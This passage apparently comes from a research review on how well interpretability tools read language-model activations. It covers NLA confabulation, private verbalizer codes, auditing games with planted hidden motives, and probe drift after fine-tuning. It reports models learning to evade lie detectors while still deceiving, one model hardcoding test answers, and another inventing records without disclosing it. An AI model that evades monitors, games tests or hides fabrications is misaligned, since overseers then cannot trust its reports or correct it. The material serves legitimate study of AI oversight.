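The warm start may be one source of confabulation. Claude could see the whole passage when it wrote the guesses, so it could include names and quotations. The verbalizer learned to write in the same style from a single activation, which often lacks those details. It may have learned to make them up, much as oracles trained on LatentQA learned to guess at details of a prompt.

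*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared whole descriptions, using a released NLA for the same Qwen model. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor rebuilt one activation from the NLA's description of that conversation and one from each of the descriptions of eight other conversations. The activation rebuilt from the matching description was closer to the real one in all 320 comparisons.

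The competing descriptions were then copies of the correct one with a single claim changed. In one case, a user's interest in trademark compliance became an interest in copyright compliance. The correct description now won only 60.2% of the comparisons. Only 35 conversations had suitable competing descriptions, and the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be no better than chance.

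A single false claim has little effect on the reconstruction error. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by 22 degrees, and a one-token edit moves it by only 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. As a result, a false claim increased the error by just 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it far more, by 1.78 degrees.

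However, the 60.2% may make the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's own description is true and creates the rivals by altering it. But Lek and colleagues found that more than 90% of the claims made by the released NLA for this model were unsupported. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where no reconstructor could be expected to favor the original. A fairer test would start from descriptions already checked against the conversation.

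### Why the reward can ignore the truth

Lek and colleagues use a small example to show that even a perfect reconstructor would leave some true statements unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and call these right, left, up and down. The reconstructor must output a vector of length 1.

Suppose the model that rebuilds the activation has no description and guesses that the activation points right. Its squared error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down. If the four directions are equally likely, the average is 2. Guessing any other direction gives the same average error, because the four directions cancel out.

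Now suppose the verbalizer truthfully writes "horizontal". This rules out up and down, which is half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor still doesn't know whether the activation is right or left. If it guesses right, the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2. The general rule for activations of length 1 is:

lowest average loss = 2 − 2 × length of the average activation that fits the description

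The average of right and left is (0, 0), which has a length of 0, so the lowest possible loss stays at 2 even if the verbalizer writes "horizontal". The loss is also 2 if it writes "vertical", which is false, because the reconstructor would then guess up or down, and either guess has a squared error of 2 whether the activation is right or left.

This is an extreme case. Descriptions of real activations will usually shift the average at least slightly, and a more specific description, such as "right", would reduce the loss to 0. Still, the example shows that a true statement and a false one can get the same reward, and that a better reconstructor wouldn't fix this.

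### Private codes

The same four directions also allow a worse outcome. Suppose the verbalizer writes "left" whenever the activation is right, and "right" whenever it is left. The reconstructor trains alongside it and learns to swap the words back, so the loss is 0 even though these descriptions are always false.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. Small models learned to predict stories built from a template, with slots for details such as a name, a place and an object. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The NLA described it as a story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror, and this description scored 0.94 on reconstruction. Changing the false words "market" and "mirror" lowered the score by 0.10 and 0.11 respectively, while changing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor was relying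 on the false words.

Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To check that they were private to each pair of models, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter. If the new reconstructor had just been worse overall, the true claims should have mattered less too.

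Nobody has found codes like these in a released NLA. In Denamganaï's tests, having another model reword a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description from a different conversation. This agrees with Anthropic's paraphrase tests. But about 5% of the rewrites did far more damage, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

Paraphrase tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but they can miss one that links one meaning to another, as the code in Dingeto's stories did. If "market" stands for "forest", the code could still work after a paraphrase changes "market" to "bazaar". To rule this out, a researcher would need to check whether the claims that matter to the reconstruction are true, or use an independent reconstructor, as Dingeto did.

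### Can training make the descriptions more truthful?

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, Flow-NLA. The reconstructor gets the description together with a noisy copy of the activation and must remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, but the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without a description, the reconstructor's best guess falls between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstruction improves and the verbalizer is rewarded for a true statement that the standard method would not reward. Training repeats this across many levels of noise.

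The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that the same team trained. Accuracy is how often another model, given only the description, correctly answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard (%) | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA (%) | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
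| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation on all three models with little loss of accuracy, and it produced fewer writing defects. But most claims were still unsupported. The new reward depends on more of the information in a description, but it still measures how well the description predicts the activation, so a false claim that improves the prediction can still increase the reward.

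A more obvious approach is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with an NLA for Qwen3-8B. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, they trained it for 50 more with an additional reward from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude read the text and four sampled continuations of it, then scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Specific, correct claims raised the score most, and wrong claims lowered it a lot.

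Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to steering, a test in which researchers inject a concept into the target model's activations and check whether the descriptions mention it. This is worrying because an injected concept is in the activation but not in the text. Lek and colleagues had warned that supervision based on the source text could bias descriptions away from information found only in the activation. The NLA's performance on the other tests did not meaningfully decline.

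The extra reward also had to be applied only briefly. When Bazzani and Mossing used it throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, but apparently because they had become vague, which made them much less useful. For a text about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA's description named two wrong universities. The description from the NLA trained with the reward throughout mentioned an academic event, probably at a university, involving Korean language or culture.

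Training for longer doesn't solve this either. In the same experiments, the NLAs got better at naming the method behind a maths answer and at telling when a book was written during the first 100 steps of training. They then got worse at both, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help more with rebuilding the activation may replace details useful to an auditor.

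Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to structure its sentences differently. Having a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. As a remedy, Dingeto prefers to train the target model itself so that chosen facts stay easy to decode.

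### Claims about what the model is thinking

Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for their themes and then testing the resulting hypotheses by other means. This approach worked well in one case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before Claude wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples. The theme of the descriptions was enough to guide the search, whether or not every detail was right.

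Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works only where it is least needed. Researchers can investigate a strange choice of language by searching the training data or changing the prompt. But auditors most want an NLA to reveal whether a production model has a hidden goal or suspects it is being tested without saying so, and researchers have no comparable way to confirm either.

Every confabulation rate given so far concerns claims about the text. The additional reward in Bazzani and Mossing's training has the same limit, because they instructed Claude to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. An NLA could therefore become more reliable about the text but not about the model. It could even become more misleading, if readers who find the checkable claims accurate start to trust the rest.

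Researchers can check a few claims that go beyond the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models trained to hide a secret word. An NLA described the difference between each trained model's activations and the original's. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, and training the NLA further on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't seen. The method needs the original model as a baseline, which an auditor may not have.

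Bazzani and Mossing tested for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. Qwen's improvement with the descriptions suggests that its activations held more of this information than its answers from the text showed, and that the NLA could recover some of it.

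These tests show that an NLA's descriptions can include information that isn't explicit in the text. But the right answers in these tests, such as a secret word or an author's native language, were known, whereas a model's reasons for acting usually aren't. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features confirmed this.

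The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The team concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch and was not planning to deceive anyone. The timing makes this conclusion reasonable, but tracing the arithmetic did not test it.

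## Do these tools help anyone predict or explain what a model does?

A reading can help an investigator even if it is partly false, as when NLA descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies. An accurate reading is useless if it only repeats what the transcript already shows. Usefulness therefore has to be tested separately from accuracy, by comparing investigators who have the tool with investigators who have everything except the tool.

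Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made the first such comparison for the Russian case in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They described the odd behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning its cause and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data within its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The results were similar or better for three other cases where an NLA had pointed to the cause. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, an auditor could probably have reached the same hypotheses without an NLA.

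### SAEs against simple baselines

Researchers can use an SAE to help train probes. If its features match concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer examples than one trained on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a front page. The SAE probes for Gemma 2 9B used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

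Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best one will find some that win by luck. To avoid this, the team chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by its performance on validation data, and then recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with an ordinary linear probe, they did no better with wrong labels and often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

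Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could spot misleading cues and mislabelled data about as well as SAE features, whose labels had seemed useful for these tasks.

*AxBench* (2025) compared methods of steering a model's text towards a chosen concept. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the score 0. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than any of the tested edits to the model.

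In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result underestimated SAEs. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of relying on labels written by a language model. They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. With these features, SAEs came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still trailed prompting.

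This suggests that SAEs contain better steering directions than the benchmark found. But the method needs labelled texts, and it tests only concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, so it doesn't help someone whose concept has no such feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is true, but it doesn't matter to a user who only wants the model to write different text.

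Probing and steering start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. Auditors hope that SAEs and other reading tools will also reveal things they didn't know to look for.

### A game with a hidden motive

An auditing game tests this directly. One team trains a secret behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know the secret try to find it with a given set of tools. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams succeeded.

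The model in that game writes replies to suit its reward model, the system that scores a language model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version that researchers built from Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is knowingly exploiting the errors of reward models, so finding the preference for chocolate isn't enough.

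A person can't play the same auditing game twice, so researchers now use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but not with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have been a roundabout way of searching for those documents, which an auditor with the training data could do directly.

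In 2026 the same team repeated the game with an NLA and an SAE that they had trained only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA when it had no access to the target's training data. Under the same condition but without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE showed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the auditor in any version of the game.

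Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditors' reports. A report won if it established that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, then used that rubric unchanged on every run. They had also added a clause crediting evidence from the target's internals, which is reasonable because an auditor without training data has little other evidence to offer. But one NLA description containing the right phrase could then supply most of what an auditor needed to win.

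The NLA helped, but the auditor still lost at least 85% of the time and didn't find significantly more odd habits with it. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered. The team read a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

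It is also unclear where the NLA got its answer. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it had learned about the Oxford study too. The activation might contain only information about chocolate, and the verbalizer might have added the connection to reward models from its own memory. The difference between layers suggests that the activation contributes something. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but it doesn't prove that the model's activations represented reward models as it wrote the recipe.

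### Fifty-six more models

A single game can't show whether a tool works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

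The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best addition raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and the continuations often revealed what the target had been trained on.

Five tools read or edited activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Activation oracles were among the best of the five, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

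SAEs did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. An activation oracle raised the number to 14, and two tools that needed no access to activations raised it to 15.

Some failures came from the agent, not the tool. One model cheated at programming by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and say it may narrow as agents improve. A tool can also waste an agent's time. Steering the target model towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

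### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues built a test from behaviours that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 replies from a target model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags anything unexpected. It then edits the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 different ways, and collects new replies to each version to see how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation of the behaviour.

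In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds the result down and adds the second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma answered 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently treated the inputs as the limits of the range because of their original names. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error more than half the time.

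CHIVE turns each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought those edits were worth trying. The correct answers come from measured rates, so they don't depend on whether the investigator's explanation was right.

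A predictor model then reads the transcript and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table gives AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
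| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help Opus predict the behaviour of a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The team tried different numbers of tool calls and token positions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, but found no improvement.

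The predictors did use the readings. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned MiniLM's limitation, so Opus correctly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel the user hadn't mentioned, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

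The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the link between them. For the 479 true claims, where the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions that Opus read stated the causal link only three times (0.6%). Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001. When the descriptions changed Opus's answer, they usually moved it towards predicting no effect, so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones.

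The same data were more useful for training. After Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, it predicted new cases about as well as Opus did from the transcript. Its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on special access to its own internals, because a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well.

### Planted and natural behaviours

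All three kinds of tool had helped in some auditing games but failed here. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the effects of fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in its activations even on unrelated text, so an auditor looking for a secret word can look for concepts that appear in the readings but not in the prompt. This doesn't work for randomNum, because the names that cause the mistake are already in the prompt and only their connection to the mistake is missing.

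The tests also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the task is to find out what a model is hiding, whereas in CHIVE it is to judge whether a given change to the prompt would matter. A tool could be good at the first task and bad at the second even if the behaviours were equally natural.

CHIVE lets predictors read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment they are supposed to predict. This rules out steering and activation patching, which are the better methods for causal questions. Nobody knows how high a score is possible without running the edits. Anyone who can sample from the model could also run the edit instead of predicting its effect. But the test still matters because auditors want to use these tools where no clean edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested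 affected what it did.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that a model scheming to fool a grader may represent its scheme more clearly than it represents the cause of a coding mistake. They also note that auditors often make claims about what a model believed, not about what caused its behaviour. But these claims tend to imply a cause. For example, a reading may suggest that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had thought this was illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive.

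### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

NLAs look more useful for finding out what a model has recognised. In tests by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B guessed facts about authors and books better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The researchers chose facts that should help a model predict the next word but that developers have probably not trained it to report. The texts were 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays by writers with nine native languages, and the researchers removed any that gave the answer away. The NLA described activations from four to eight random points in each text.

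Some of the gain may come from the NLA's training, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, wrote the lists of features for its warm start. The verbalizer could have learned from these lists to comment on things like a text's period or its author's background. A fairer comparison would train a copy of Qwen the same way, but give it the text instead of the activation.

Another of their tests is closer to CHIVE. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered that last question wrongly, the researchers asked it again without the mark to find out whether the mark had caused the error. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to judge whether it had, using the NLA's description at that mark. Scores rose over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving. Giving the NLA activations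 from 28 layers and from earlier tokens improved most other results, but not this one. One explanation is that activations hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which would also explain the CHIVE result.

The NLA's descriptions sometimes indicated that Qwen was making something up. When a broken tool made office tasks impossible, Qwen invented records without disclosing it, and some descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without fabrication falsely indicated it. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

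It isn't clear when to stop training an NLA. Longer training made the NLAs worse at some tasks, such as dating books, but for most of the 500 steps they kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts. A developer who decided when to stop by testing how well the NLA reveals secret words would therefore lose some of its ability to date books.

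## Does a validated tool stay valid when the model is trained further?

A reading tool is fitted to one version of a model, but developers keep fine-tuning their models for new tasks and compressing them to run more cheaply. A tool that passed every test on the old version may fail on the new one.

A probe can stop working after further training even if the model loses no information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and a probe for personal data uses only the first. Texts with personal data give (2, 0) and texts without it give (−2, 0), so the probe is always right. Further training could move the distinction to the second number, giving (0, 2) and (0, −2). The old probe's input would then be 0 for every text, so its output would be the same with or without personal data. A newly trained probe would work, and so would the old one if we swapped the two numbers first.

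### Drift and repair

Dingeto measured this kind of drift in the small models trained on template stories. In all three runs, probes for details such as the place in a story fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. In all six pairs tested, the probes also failed on models trained from a different random seed.

To repair the probes, Dingeto collected about 7,000 pairs of activations by running the same texts through both models, then fitted an affine map that turns one model's activations into the other's. Fitting the map needs no labels, because it only has to make the activations match. The map restored the probes' original accuracy in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the models' representations had changed shape as well as rotated.

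Realignment can't help if training has destroyed the information. When Dingeto trained a target model to bring its activations closer to an NLA's reconstructions of them, newly trained probes failed too. Training a new probe is therefore a good way to tell whether the representation has drifted or the information has been lost, though it requires labels.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found the same problem in two finished models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained linear probes for four properties, then tested them unchanged after twelve kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70.

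Duan suggests that quantization does less damage because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which also tends to preserve its activations. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. The 1,680 fine-tuned cases come from only four training runs on each model, tested with different probes and layers, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 1,680 independent cases.

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table gives medians across all updates, including quantization. Recall is the share of positive cases the probe catches when it raises false alarms on 1% of negative cases.

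| Probe | AUROC before update | Change in AUROC | Change in recall | Cases with AUROC down by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

A probe used as an alarm can miss many more cases after fine-tuning even if its AUROC barely falls. The AUROC of the probe for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases it caught fell by about 12 percentage points. The refusal probe stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning concerned refusals, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always make the probe for it unreliable.

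Realignment worked here too. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. All 111 stale probes in the repair experiment met this lenient standard, and most did much better. The probes for personal data returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same text in both models.

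This is reassuring for anyone monitoring a property that the old model already represented, but less so for an auditor looking for something new. The map is trained to predict the old model's activations. Its training does not reward preserving information that only the new model holds, so a secret learned in fine-tuning could be lost when the new activations are mapped to the old ones.

### Tools that survive fine-tuning

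Fine-tuning a model seems to degrade activation oracles less than it degrades probes. Oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the original models still recovered some secrets from fine-tuned versions. Retraining an oracle takes only about 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B, but it can make the oracle less reliable. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles became worse at finding a hidden word when they were trained on the model hiding it.

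The evidence for NLAs is similar but thinner. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried an NLA on models with secret words, and it worked on most of them. Training the NLA further on fine-tuned models improved it, so it had not transferred perfectly at first. An NLA also succeeded in the auditing game run by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, but this is better evidence that it can handle new text than that it can handle a new version of the model.

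A linear map may even connect different model families. The forum post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* describes mapping SAE features from Qwen2.5 into the activation space of Gemma 3 and then describing them with a verbalizer made for Gemma. The descriptions reliably matched the features' original meanings. As with Dingeto's probes, the tool needed a mapping first.

Part of the contrast between probes and verbalizers probably comes from how researchers score them. Duan compared each probe with its own performance before the update, so any decline was visible. Oracles are compared with other methods, so one that usually misses the secret word still counts as a success if the others do worse, even if fine-tuning has made it much less accurate. Oracles also train on activations from several layers and many kinds of text, which might make them less sensitive to small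 shifts than a probe that depends on one direction. Nobody has tested this by measuring probes and oracles on the same series of updates.

The size of the change also matters. Dingeto's probes fell to near chance while the small models were still learning from ordinary training. Most of Duan's probes remained usable after LoRA, which makes a restricted change to a finished model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a lie detector while training Llama models. The detector always passed the reply through an unchanged copy of the starting model and read the activations there, so drift in the trained models couldn't affect it. When they refitted the detector to the trained models' activations, the measured rate of undetected deception stayed the same, within the variation between runs. This doesn't show that a detector fitted before training still works on the trained model's activations, because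 the original detector never read them.

Keeping an old copy of the model as the reader is a simple way to avoid drift, but the copy can respond only to what is in the text. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses this limitation as a control. One of its fine-tuned test models has information about the user's gender but produces replies denying this. The study runs each transcript through both this model and the original. If a detector separates lies from honest replies only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it must be responding to that model's state, because both models receive the same text.

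### When a reading becomes a training signal

An unchanged copy protects a detector from accidental drift, but not from training that rewards the model for replies that get past the detector. The model can then learn to pass the detector instead of acquiring the property the detector is supposed to measure. Readings can also fail when someone deliberately tries to defeat them.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of replies in which a labeller has chosen the better one. They simulated a cheap labeller who prefers a plausible lie to the truth, unless the lie detector flags it for an expert. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance of choosing the truth over an undetected lie was:

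e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e²) = 0.27

The model's best strategy was to lie without being caught, because an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie only 12% of the time.

When the model could explore by generating its own replies during training, in the worst cases it learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of its replies. With a more accurate detector, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model became mostly honest. Training only on a fixed set of replies kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

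In 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment on larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the labelling data, the share of replies that were deceptive but undetected fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one. Rejecting every flagged reply worked about as well as sending it to an expert.

Better oversight explains only part of this trend. Larger models also deceived less before reinforcement learning began, and a penalty kept each model close to its starting point. The result for the largest model comes from a single run. Its 14% rate of undetected deception is still high, and the detector used rarely flagged lies the model told without being asked to.

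A model can pass the detector without becoming honest. In one example, an activist asks an AI assistant how her protest is going. The assistant has learned that her personal data leaked to the company she is protesting against. In this role, a model trained with a detector that caught 80% of lies praised her work, warned her about police and counter-protesters, and left out the leak. Its reply scored 0.0009 on the detector, lower than the 0.0043 for a truthful reply from another training run.

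Such replies can also mislead the judges that researchers use to measure deception. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the judge prompt from the 2025 study rated 57.5% of replies as deceptive, while a stricter prompt rated 74%. A person reviewed the 33 replies on which the two prompts disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and called 28 deceptive. The 2025 study may therefore have underestimated deception where training had taught models to be evasive.

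Detectors also have to fit the data used in training. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors for Qwen models on a different dataset, the detectors had to flag more than 30% of truthful replies to catch 90% of lies. A developer who sent every flagged reply to an expert would lose much of the saving.

### Updating the probe as the model changes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes even more directly, updating the target model after each reply so that its activations would score as less harmful or less dishonest on the probes. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them completely but still complied with harmful requests.

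The results were much better when the researchers updated the probes after every change to the model. On 100 prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The replies remained coherent, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to report.

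Training against harmfulness made the models less harmful, but they rarely refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other replies were garbled. The probes provided no training signal for what a good reply would be.

The paper argues that this training doesn't prevent later monitoring. New probes reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to probe performance on the original models. But the test used labelled replies from the same source as the probes' training data. A new probe could do well on it by recognising that a given text is dishonest and still miss the lies the trained model continues to tell. Checking for this would require testing the probes on those lies.

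### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto proposes a different use of probes in training. The method, called RECAP, rewards the target model for keeping chosen facts easy to decode, and doesn't penalise it for what those facts are. It adds small linear classifiers to the model and trains them together:

total loss = next-token loss + w × classifiers' loss

The constant w sets how much the classifiers' loss counts in training. One classifier might have to tell from an activation whether the word "forest" appeared recently. The correct answer depends only on the text, so the model can't lower this loss by changing what the classifier is supposed to find. Dingeto then measures success with fresh probes, in case the model and the classifiers have developed an encoding that works only for those classifiers.

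In the small story models, RECAP made the chosen details fully decodable while increasing next-token loss by 0.001 nats. This increase means that the model gives the correct next token about 0.1% less probability, on a geometric average. The private codes in NLA descriptions of these stories also disappeared.

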